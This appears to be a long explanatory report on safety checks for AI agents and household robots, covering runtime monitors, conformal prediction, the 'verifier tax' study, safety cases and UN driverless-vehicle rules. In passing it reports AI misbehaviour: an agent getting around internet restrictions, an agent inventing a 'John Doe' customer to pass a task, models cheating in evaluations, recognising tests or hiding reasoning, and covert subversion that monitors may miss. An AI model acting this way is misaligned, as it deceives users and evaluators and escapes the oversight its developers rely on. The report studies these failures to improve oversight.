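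Some newer filters take account of what objects are. Tsai and colleagues describe one that restricted a robot arm's movements differently when it carried a cup of water than when it carried a dry sponge, and stopped the arm from putting a metal cup in a microwave. Another, called CORE, infers from camera images where a robot should not go. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, CORE's remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

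### Failure detectors

A filter that looks a fraction of a second ahead won't detect a danger that builds up over minutes, such as a stove left on while the robot is in another room. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for such cases. An engineer chooses a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state. The software then counts how often each state was followed by each of the others in recorded runs. It uses those counts to calculate the probability that the robot will avoid an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold.

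For example, suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is away, the robot returns in 70% of the recorded steps, stays away within the time limit in 20% and exceeds the limit in 10%. The chance that it exceeds the limit before returning is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.7), or 12.5%. If a return counts as safe, the robot has an 87.5% chance of staying safe, so the detector would intervene if its threshold were 90%.

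ProbGuard reports tests of two interventions on a simulated household agent that ran on GPT-4o mini. One intervention stopped the task, and the other added a warning to the model's prompt and let it plan again.

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn and plan again | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

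The warning reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, the figure later reviews quote, and the agent still completed about four-fifths as many tasks as before. That is a much better trade-off than stopping the agent at the 50% threshold. But one run in seven was still unsafe, partly because the warning is only text and the model can ignore it. The detector had learned from 30 recorded runs per task, while by the researchers' own analysis, a formal guarantee for their household models would need between 530 and about 100,000.

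The same study also covers driving, where its abstract reports warnings up to 15.84 seconds ahead with no false alarms. At the threshold behind that result, the average warning time in the seven scenarios ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds. A 0.01-second warning is useless because the detector takes about 0.1 seconds to run. With a stricter threshold, the detector gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning but also raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

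False alarms add up over a long task. Suppose a detector checks the table robot once a second for ten minutes, and each check has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The detector will interrupt 45% of harmless jobs, and a household may well switch it off.

### Asking for help

A robot clearing a table can ask when it is unsure what someone wants. Asking about every plate would make it useless, but without asking at all it would sometimes remove things it shouldn't, such as medicine. KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide when to ask.

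A language model first lists a few possible next actions and gives each a probability. Beforehand, the developers collect calibration cases, in which people have marked the correct action. For each case they calculate a score of 1 minus the probability the model gave to that action, so a high score means that the model did badly. They sort the scores and pick a threshold. With n cases and a target error rate ε, the threshold is the score in position

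k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and a 10% target, k is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

Suppose that score is 0.72. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action the model gives a probability of at least 0.28. If "take the plates and leave the pill box" has a probability of 0.50 and "take everything" has 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks which one the user means. If only one action remains, the robot goes ahead.

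The correct action is guaranteed to be among those kept at least 90% of the time. This guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the new case and the 99 old ones are equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions, and in 90 of them it is no higher than the threshold. The guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, but with a bad model the agent keeps more actions and asks more often.

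The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases, so with one particular set of 99, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The 90% also averages over kinds of request. Suppose the robot keeps the correct action 95% of the time for ordinary objects and 45% of the time for other people's belongings. If belongings make up 10% of the calibration cases, the overall figure is 90%, which matches the target. In a shared flat where they make up 40% of requests, the overall figure falls to 75%. The calculation would not show this drop, because it relies on requests in the new home being exchangeable with the calibration cases, and here they are not.

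The makers could recalibrate the robot in each home, but at three requests a day, collecting 99 cases would take more than a month. Someone would also have to review a random sample of the tasks the robot did without asking. The robot gets an answer only when it asks, so a calibration set built from its questions alone would leave out the mistakes it made when it was confident.

Later adaptive versions of the method adjust the threshold after each error, which controls the average error rate over a long period but gives no protection on the first evening in a new home. The ProbGuard paper cites monitors that use conformal prediction to forecast a system's future states. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts KnowNo among the methods that check a robot's decisions, and reports that such methods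 get significantly worse when conditions change.

### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action leaves the task unfinished, so the agent must find an acceptable way to complete it. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do this on the 50 airline and 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, using two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the simplest arrangement, the model acted directly. In the strictest, the same model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against written rules, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing an order. After a rejection, the agent could revise its proposal. If the checker rejected three attempts in a row, the third went ahead anyway, which happened in fewer than 1.5% of runs.

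| Model and tasks | Completed, no checker | Completed safely, no checker | Completed, with checker | Completed safely, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Sah and colleagues report that, for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, the checker intercepted 94.1% of proposals that broke the rules, but the model completed only 0.6% of the tasks correctly and within the rules. An intermediate arrangement, whose checker did not have the written rules, reached 5.3% in one setting, and every other result was below 5%. Planning and checking also made the agents process 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text.

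In this study, the checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions, and agents safely completed fewer than 5% of tasks. Safe completion was at least as rare without the checker, and for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks it rose from 0.7% without the checker to 4.7% with it. The usual summary of the study gives only the first two figures, which makes the checker seem more harmful to the agents' work than the table shows.

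Sah and colleagues attribute the low rates to agents that can't find a permitted alternative after a rejection. That would explain failed tasks, but not why GPT-OSS-20B completed 20.9% of the retail tasks while breaking a rule. In those runs, a violation must have got past the checker. Most of that model's retail violations involved invented customer or order numbers. In one run without a checker, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" at postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the run counted as a success.

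The paper acknowledges that a checker that only reads text is poor at detecting whether an identifier is genuine. Here the checker was also the same model as the agent, so it was probably prone to some of the same errors. As a better check, the paper proposes that ordinary software reject any identifier that did not appear in an earlier database result, which requires a simple lookup rather than judgement.

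The finding comes from one study of two fairly small models. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent leading models break the customer-service rules much less often, and that nearly half of the original airline tasks contain errors. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence Very Low and call for replication. They also describe a system, Agent-C, that prevents a model from writing a forbidden tool call and steers it to a permitted one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. So enforcement doesn't always reduce task success. The effect depends largely on whether the agent gets a usable alternative or only a refusal.

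### When the checks themselves can err

Many rules depend on a detector that is sometimes wrong. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much risk remains. In its example, an agent uses a tool to remove sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside company. File A has a 90% chance of containing sensitive data, file B has a 20% chance, and the tool fails 10% of the time. Sensitive data leaks if B contains any, or if A does and the tool fails.

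If the three events are independent, the risk from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%

But the tool may fail on the kind of data A contains, which raises A's risk to 10%. If those failures never occur when B is sensitive, the total risk is 10% + 20% = 30%. A company that blocks any transfer with a leak risk of 30% or more would allow this one under the first calculation and block it under the second.

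The difference is larger when an agent repeats a check. A redaction tool that missed a name the first time will probably miss it again, so running it twice probably won't cut its failure rate from 10% to 1%, as it would if the two runs failed independently.

Finding the exact worst case takes too long for complicated tasks, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that can overstate the risk but never understate it. On two sets of agent tasks, it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. It blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the limit and very few others. The experiment shows that the approximation is accurate, but it doesn't measure how many real leaks the method would prevent, because the researchers generated the detectors' error rates at random.

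Over a long task, the worst-case estimate becomes too pessimistic to be useful. If an agent combines 50 files that each have a 2% chance of containing sensitive data, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the files are independent. The monitor would then block the transfer or ask a person to approve it, and people who receive too many requests stop reading them. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't make the detectors fail, which is doubtful for an agent that reads email from strangers.

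### Where safety belongs

Developers can also train the policy itself to avoid danger. SafeVLA, from 2025, does this for vision-language-action models with constrained learning. Training maximises the reward for completing tasks, subject to a limit on a separate measure of harm:

maximise E[task reward] subject to E[safety cost] ≤ limit

While the average cost is above the limit, training increases the penalty on that cost, so a policy can't make up for frequent collisions by working faster.

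The best argument for training safety into the policy is that the policy is the component that must understand the scene. A policy that has learned to leave medicine alone can carry on with the plates, whereas one that an outside check keeps stopping may get stuck. The HazardArena experiment supports this view, because training on demonstrations of refusal almost eliminated dangerous completions on a real robot arm with no loss of performance on safe tasks.

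Kim and colleagues reply that training can't provide a barrier that the policy is unable to bypass. If a well-trained model misjudges an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops its mistake from reaching the motors. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, and a policy can meet a limit on average cost while still causing a very rare disaster. They argue that robots need separate modules for monitoring, which assesses risk in perception, planning and control, and for intervention, which has one gate for plans and another for motor commands. They want several modules because each kind of check misses some dangers. A collision filter can't detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model is too slow to prevent a collision.

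The case for separate modules is strongest for physical limits, where a short program and a few sensors can enforce a rule whatever the policy does. It is weaker for the gate that judges plans, because moving the judgement into a separate module doesn't make it reliable. The gate also has to understand context, so it will usually contain another large learned model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can hallucinate and that attackers can manipulate them. In HazardArena, for example, the model judge did not flag throwing valuables in the bin.

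Kim and colleagues accept that training improves a model's typical behaviour, so the practical disagreement is about how much to rely on training and how much on external limits and checks. Speed, force and access limits belong outside the policy, because simple software can enforce them. Decisions about medicine and other people's belongings need both training and a second check, which is more useful the less its mistakes overlap with the policy's. Suppose the policy attempts something dangerous in 2% of tasks and the check misses 10% of dangerous plans. If the mistakes are independent, 0.2% of tasks go wrong. If the missed 10% includes every dangerous plan the policy attempts, 2% of tasks go wrong, the same as with no check.

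Makers can find out where their system falls between those figures only by testing the policy and the gate together on staged hazards. They should also test the policy in simulation with the gate switched off, because a gate that catches most mistakes can hide a policy that gets worse with each update.

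## Building a safety case and having it reviewed

By this stage the makers of the table robot have a list of hazards, thousands of test results and a set of runtime limits. Someone still has to decide whether the robot is safe enough to sell. A safety case sets out the reasoning behind that decision so that other people can challenge it. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Engineers now also write them for cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, and United Nations vehicle rules require them.

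### The parts of a case

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot leaves medicine where it is". Evidence is an observation, measurement or proof, such as the record of 300 staged trials with pill boxes. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. Here it would have to include reasons to think that the robot's behavior at staged tables is a good guide to its behavior at real ones.

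Developers sometimes present evidence without explaining why it supports their claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for AI systems that puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure to carry out an attack in testing supports that claim only if the testers gave it good tools, tried hard to get it to succeed and could tell whether it was holding back. The developer has to show all of this in the argument.

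An assumption is a claim that the argument relies on without showing that it is true, such as that people approach the robot at no more than 1.5 m/s. Bloomfield and Rushby consider assumptions about a system's surroundings among the hardest and most error-prone parts of engineering it.

A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can contradict the claim (the robot once moved a pill box), cast doubt on the evidence (the scorer's camera couldn't see under the napkin) or give a reason the evidence may not support the claim (every trial took place in the same 30 kitchens). The makers can answer a defeater with new evidence, a change to the robot or a narrower claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want a case to be indefeasible, which roughly means nobody can name a remaining doubt that would change the decision.

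*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced AI system is safe into four categories: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, controls would stop it, it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first three also suit smaller harms. A motor that can't crush a hand supports an argument from inability, and a monitor that blocks fast movements supports one from control. An argument that the agent will leave medicine alone depends mostly on whether its policy is trustworthy, which is the hardest of these to show.

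### A case for the table robot

The makers' top claim might be that version 4 of the robot breaks a safety requirement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks when clearing one dining table for adults who live in the home, with objects of up to 1.5 kg and no lit candles. All figures here are invented.

Because the claim contains a number, a reviewer can object to the claim itself as well as to the evidence. If 10,000 homes use the robot every evening, the limit allows up to ten violations a night. That may be tolerable if nearly all of them involve slightly tilted mugs, but not if they involve knives within a child's reach. The makers would need a separate, stricter claim for severe injuries.

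| Subclaim | Evidence and argument | Assumption | Defeater and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirements cover the serious hazards | Two teams listed hazards separately, and visits to 40 homes added few new ones | The 40 homes resemble customers' homes | Nobody had considered pets. The makers added a dog to the hazard list and the tests |
| The policy breaks a requirement in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks | 6,000 clean trials, 20 in each of 300 kitchens | Results within a kitchen have a correlation of at most 0.05 | Trials in one kitchen are alike. At that correlation, 6,000 trials are worth about 3,080 independent ones, and the limit needs 2,995 |
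| Near people, the hand stays below 0.5 m/s whatever the policy outputs | A proof about the monitor program, and braking tests with full mugs and the heaviest load | The sensors report distances correctly | A chair can hide a child from the main sensor. The makers added a sensor on the arm, and the robot slows if the two disagree |
| The makers can detect a rise in failures and withdraw a version quickly | In a drill, staff found a planted fault in 20 robots and restored the old version within a day | The robots stay connected | Households rarely report near misses. The robots now log every intervention by the monitor |

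One defeater is still open. Testers laid the tables themselves and used only medicine in boxes, bottles or blister packs. People also leave loose tablets on a napkin, and the robot throws used napkins away. None of the 6,000 trials included this, so their clean record doesn't rule out this failure. Even rare loose tablets could push the failure rate over the limit. If 1 table in 500 has them and the robot bins them every time, this failure alone would occur in 2 of every 1,000 tasks, twice the limit.

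The makers could stage several hundred trials with loose tablets. Having the robot put napkins on a tray for a person to check would probably be better, because this works even if the robot never recognises a tablet. Until they do one of these, a reviewer should reject the top claim as written.

### Claims about language and feedback

The subclaim about the policy depends on three further claims that the makers of a conventional machine would not need.

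One claim in the safety case is that the robot interprets instructions as the speaker intended. If the same testers write both the request and the pass criteria, the test can't reveal a condition they forgot. A better test has people from many homes ask the robot to clear a table. Before the robot moves, each speaker privately writes down what should go and what should stay, and afterwards somebody compares the note with the table. A question from the robot shouldn't count as a mistake, but the makers need to limit the number of questions, or a robot that asks about every plate would pass.

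The makers also have to claim that the feedback represents the people the robot affects, including those who never give it an order. Suppose 90 of 100 judges have no young children and approve 95% of the clips in which the robot leaves knives on a low rack, while the other ten are parents of young children and approve only 20%. The pooled approval is 87.5%, which looks like strong support for behaviour that the parents mostly reject. Recruiting more parents would help, but a safety requirement shouldn't depend on who is in the majority. The makers should report each group's verdicts separately and write a rule wherever a group at risk objects. Somebody also has to argue on behalf of toddlers, who can't compare clips themselves.

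The remaining claim is that the reward model is still valid for the policy that training produced. Suppose its rankings match people's on 88% of comparisons from early in training but on only 64% of comparisons between clips of the finished policy. Only the second figure is relevant to the claim, and it is poor. The evidence is also circular if the makers scored their tests with the same reward model, because the policy learned to score well on that model.

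A robot with 6,000 clean trials still needs a valid reward model if it will operate outside the scenes it was tested in. Direct tests of behaviour are better evidence wherever they exist, but they cover a limited set of scenes, and the training signal is one of the few reasons to expect good behaviour elsewhere. If the makers can't defend the reward model, they should narrow the operating domain to what they have tested.

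### What AMLAS and UL 4600 require

The best-known method for building the part of a safety case that covers a learned component is the University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). It combines ready-made argument patterns with a six-stage process for producing the evidence. Developers define the component's role in the larger system, write its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the trained model, and check that it still works after installing it.

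The method takes considerable work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to the pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system, using a demonstrator that runs in a simulator, and counts 34 resulting items of safety evidence. The table robot's policy does far more than detect pedestrians, so its safety case would probably take more work.

AMLAS specifies what developers must justify but leaves them to judge how much data is enough and how many errors are tolerable. University of York guidance on verification also acknowledges that assumptions about the environment are hard to specify and check, and that learned models can be hard to analyse.

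AMLAS also fits feedback-trained agents imperfectly. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), its safety requirements always concern performance and robustness, and it covers offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as whether a photograph contains a pedestrian. Whether the robot should remove a half-finished drink, however, depends on whose drink it is. The makers can still use the six stages, but they have to add the claims about speakers, judges and the reward model themselves.

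UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole product and is intended mainly for vehicles that drive without human supervision. A developer has to produce a complete safety case, work through a long list of topics, and submit the case to an independent assessor. The developer also has to choose safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim has stopped being true in service. For the table robot, one indicator could be the number of times the monitor slows the arm per 1,000 tasks.

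The list of topics in UL 4600 helps developers avoid overlooking hazards, because they have to give a reason for leaving something out. But the standard sets no pass mark, such as an acceptable crash rate or a required number of test miles, so two companies could both conform to it with vehicles that differ considerably in safety. The developer has to argue that a given level of risk is acceptable, and the assessor judges that argument.

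### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Developers of software assistants took up safety cases much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that companies be able to explain why they think their most advanced systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

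The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the main technical measures. Developers should check training tasks for loopholes and penalise models that exploit them. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run. To test their containment, they should have unfinished versions of the model attack it, and they should keep transcripts in storage that nobody can rewrite. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, since training could then teach the model to hide its reasoning.

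IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the proposal, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. In their performance reviews, managers responsible for the run would be held accountable for the case and for any incidents. The run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time.

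These practices are sensible, but a safety case also needs explicit claims and evidence for them. For example, storage that nobody can rewrite supports the claim that an agent cannot falsify the record of what it did, but OpenAI would still have to show that the agent can't interfere before the record reaches storage. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the full list would be a huge improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. He is right, because even a blocked attempt contradicts the claim that training produced a well-behaved model.

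The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use of the finished model. Most earlier work on AI safety cases, by contrast, concentrates on deployment and neglects development, according to Feakins and colleagues. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because the test aircraft didn't crash. A developer needs one safety case for both development and deployment, since the reward chosen during training can later cause a coding agent to delete a file.

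#### What outsiders can check

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases. The September document gives guidelines for writing one, so a reader can't use it to judge the argument for any particular model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire may receive more, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment.

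The detailed terms, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, are narrower. Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, and its terms specifically include safety case documentation. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

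- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The claim about internal use depends heavily on the claim about detection. If OpenAI's monitors have a 50% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, four attempts would all go unnoticed 6% of the time, so a clean record wouldn't rule out several real attempts. Apollo should therefore test detection first, for example by planting attempts and counting how many the monitors catch.

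Apollo can publish its conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that assessors cannot read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.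 The agreements allow useful tests of particular claims, but none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

### Criticisms and replies

**Confirmation bias.** Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Feakins and colleagues call this kind of exercise "paper safety". They see the same worry in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases would harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

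Someone other than the safety case's author should have the time and authority to look for defeaters, and the author should have to publish those that remain. OpenAI's guidelines include written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why. Another proposal is a separate "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, but Feakins and colleagues note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected it. A developer can test its own review process by planting a known flaw in a draft and seeing who finds it.

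A safety case also rarely gives an overall probability that its top claim is true. This probability can't be calculated from a reviewer's confidence in each step alone, because it also depends on how the doubts are related. If an argument has ten necessary steps and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is about 60% if the doubts are independent, but could be as high as 95% if they all have the same cause. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed published methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods could give implausible results.

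Several independent reviewers can do better than a formula by giving their own probabilities for each subclaim before they confer. If two are 95% sure that the reward model is valid and the third is 40% sure, the developer knows to investigate that subclaim next. But formal independence does not guarantee a careful review. Haddon-Cave also criticised the Nimrod programme's independent adviser for endorsing work it had not properly checked.

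Reviewers usually depend on the developer's evidence, and a developer can mislead them without falsifying anything. For example, a reviewer who received only one of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol could not have known how much that estimate depended on the scoring of runs in which the model cheated. With the raw results, reviewers can rescore the runs, count discarded ones and check whether the trials used the released version. They should also choose some scenarios themselves, because even complete records cover only what the developer tried.

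### Whether safety cases improve decisions

The evidence for the benefits of safety cases is mostly practitioners' experience. For a 2017 NASA report, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits of assurance cases, which include safety cases. We can learn from such a study how engineers think the method helps, but not what they would have decided without it.

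The good safety records of industries that use safety cases don't prove that safety cases work, because those industries also have strong regulators, accident investigators and decades of experience with similar designs. Feakins and colleagues add that AI developers can't claim even this support if they adopt the name without the methods. A fairer test would give two groups of reviewers the same evidence about a robot, with several serious flaws planted in it. One group would receive it as a structured safety case and the other as ordinary test reports. The experimenters would then count how many flaws each group found and how often it wrongly approved the robot.

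For now, the best reason to require a safety case is that it gives reviewers specific statements to challenge. Reviewers should ask the following questions about the table robot, most of which also apply to a car or a coding agent.

| Question | Answer that should stop approval |
|---|---|
| Which version, tasks, users and homes does the top claim cover? | The makers tested a different version, or the robot can't detect when it has left its domain |
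| Why is this failure rate acceptable? | The makers give only an average, which could hide severe injuries |
| How do you know that the robot did what the speaker meant? | The testers wrote both the requests and the pass marks |
| Whose judgements trained the robot? | The makers don't know, or a group at risk rejects behaviour that the pooled judgements favour |
| When did people last check the reward model? | Before the final round of training |
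| What prevents severe harm if the policy is wrong? | Nothing, or only a second copy of the same model |
| What is the best reason to think the case is wrong? | The makers can't name one, or they name one that could break the claimed limit and have no answer to it |
| May reviewers see every run and choose some of the tests? | No |
| What result in service would make you withdraw the robot? | The makers have set no threshold, or nobody has the authority to act on it |

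## What certification requires of vehicles, home robots and assistants

A reviewer can advise against selling the table robot until its makers deal with loose tablets, but the makers can ignore the advice unless the law lets someone refuse approval. In many countries, a driverless car will soon need approval from a government authority that has examined its safety case. Home robots mostly must meet general product-safety law, and voluntary standards provide the details. A general-purpose software assistant needs no approval before release in the EU or the United States, though its developer has a growing list of duties.

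### The UN rules on driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for vehicles, adopted two sets of rules on automated driving. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two sets have largely the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties and have different legal effects.

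| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement, whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea | 1998 Agreement, whose members include the United States, China and Canada |
| Legal effect | Binding on countries that apply it, which accept each other's approvals | A template that each country can adopt, adapt or decline |
| Who examines the safety case | A government approval authority | Depends on national law; can be an assessor the country designates |
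| Position in December 2026 | Not yet in force | Established on 24 June, but without effect until a country puts it into national law |

The approval regulation, No. 185, will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object, according to a legal notice from the United Nations (2026). The notice, dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. Blocking the regulation would take objections from 13 of the 62 members, and those that voted in June were unanimous. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules also expected January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a much earlier date, roughly one month after the vote. That figure may come from confusing the effective date with the date of the notice,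 which the UN issued five weeks after the vote.

The global technical regulation needed no such waiting period, but it requires much less of governments. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the American vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country should start a process to incorporate some or all of the regulation into national law. A country that decides it can't do so sends the forum a written explanation.

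In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the global text into its own regulations, because American makers certify their own vehicles and federal standards have to be specific and objective, which a rule based on safety cases is not. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and plans to take comments until July 2027. China told the working party that its national regulation builds on the global text and adds more detailed provisions.

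#### Who must comply

The approval regulation applies to makers of cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It covers systems that do all the driving within a stated operating domain, including those that sometimes need a person to take over.

Neither set of new rules covers assisted driving. They therefore exclude Li Auto's system, one of the few on sale that accept spoken driving instructions, because its cars still need a supervising driver. These cars come under separate rules on driver assistance. The UN regulation on such systems, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leaves responsibility with the driver even when the system starts a manoeuvre.

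An approval covers a type of vehicle and its automated driving system, but does not by itself allow a company to run a robotaxi service. In Britain, for example, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds separate requirements for authorisation, operator licensing and supervision in use (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, which national authorities or their technical services apply.

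#### What the maker has to show

The maker first needs a safety management system, meaning documented procedures for finding hazards, assigning responsibility and controlling changes throughout the vehicle's life. Internal and external auditors check it periodically. The maker then submits a safety case showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. The case must state the conditions in which the system can drive, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting.

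The supporting tests combine simulation, test tracks and real roads. The authority assesses whether each test environment is suitable, and can demand demonstrations or further tests. Shortly before the June vote, delegates proposed that makers also document every simulator's scope and limitations, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Such documentation would help an authority spot a simulator that, like LIBERO, barely distinguishes good policies from poor ones.

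Each vehicle must also record safety-related data, protect it from tampering and let investigators retrieve it in a standard format. Once the vehicle is in service, the maker has to monitor its performance, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities.

The rules set no permitted crash rate and no minimum number of test miles. One requirement is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". According to the forum's own record, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on management, the safety case and reporting than on strict pass/fail tests.

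Draft guidance also treats the competent and careful driver used for comparison as a general concept and expects each maker to explain how it applied the concept, so two makers could choose different benchmarks. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities could therefore receive their first applications before the forum adopts guidance on how to judge them.

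Britain also found that Regulation 185 contains requirements with no specific provision for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs's (2026) summary of a September 2026 British paper. Authorities can still assess these requirements, but they may do so differently, and the 1958 Agreement obliges the other members to accept the result.

#### Learned driving policies

The rules don't depend on the technology, so a maker can seek approval for a car in which one network does everything from interpreting camera images to planning a path. In October 2026, Japan proposed reviewing whether such end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Japan is concerned that engineers can see little of how these systems reach decisions, can have trouble reproducing a failure, and may be unable to find its cause after an accident. A working group will consider this in a second phase, and its final drafts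 are due by January 2029.

The second phase also covers two problems that have affected or could affect the robotaxis described earlier. One is what a car should do when it expects remote help and none comes, as happened to Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut. The other is how to approve driving software that one company supplies to several vehicle makers, as NVIDIA plans to do. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency have suggested approving the driving system as a separate unit. This would avoid repeating the assessment for every vehicle, but the supplier might withhold information from the vehicle maker, and it could be unclear who is legally responsible for a crash.

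#### What the rules cover about instructions

The UN rules cover a few commands, mainly those for switching the system on and off. When someone tries to activate automated driving, the system must immediately indicate whether the attempt succeeded. Meeting this requirement doesn't show that the system understands ordinary language. If a passenger asks for "the airport" and the car drives safely and legally to the wrong one, it has still met the driving requirements.

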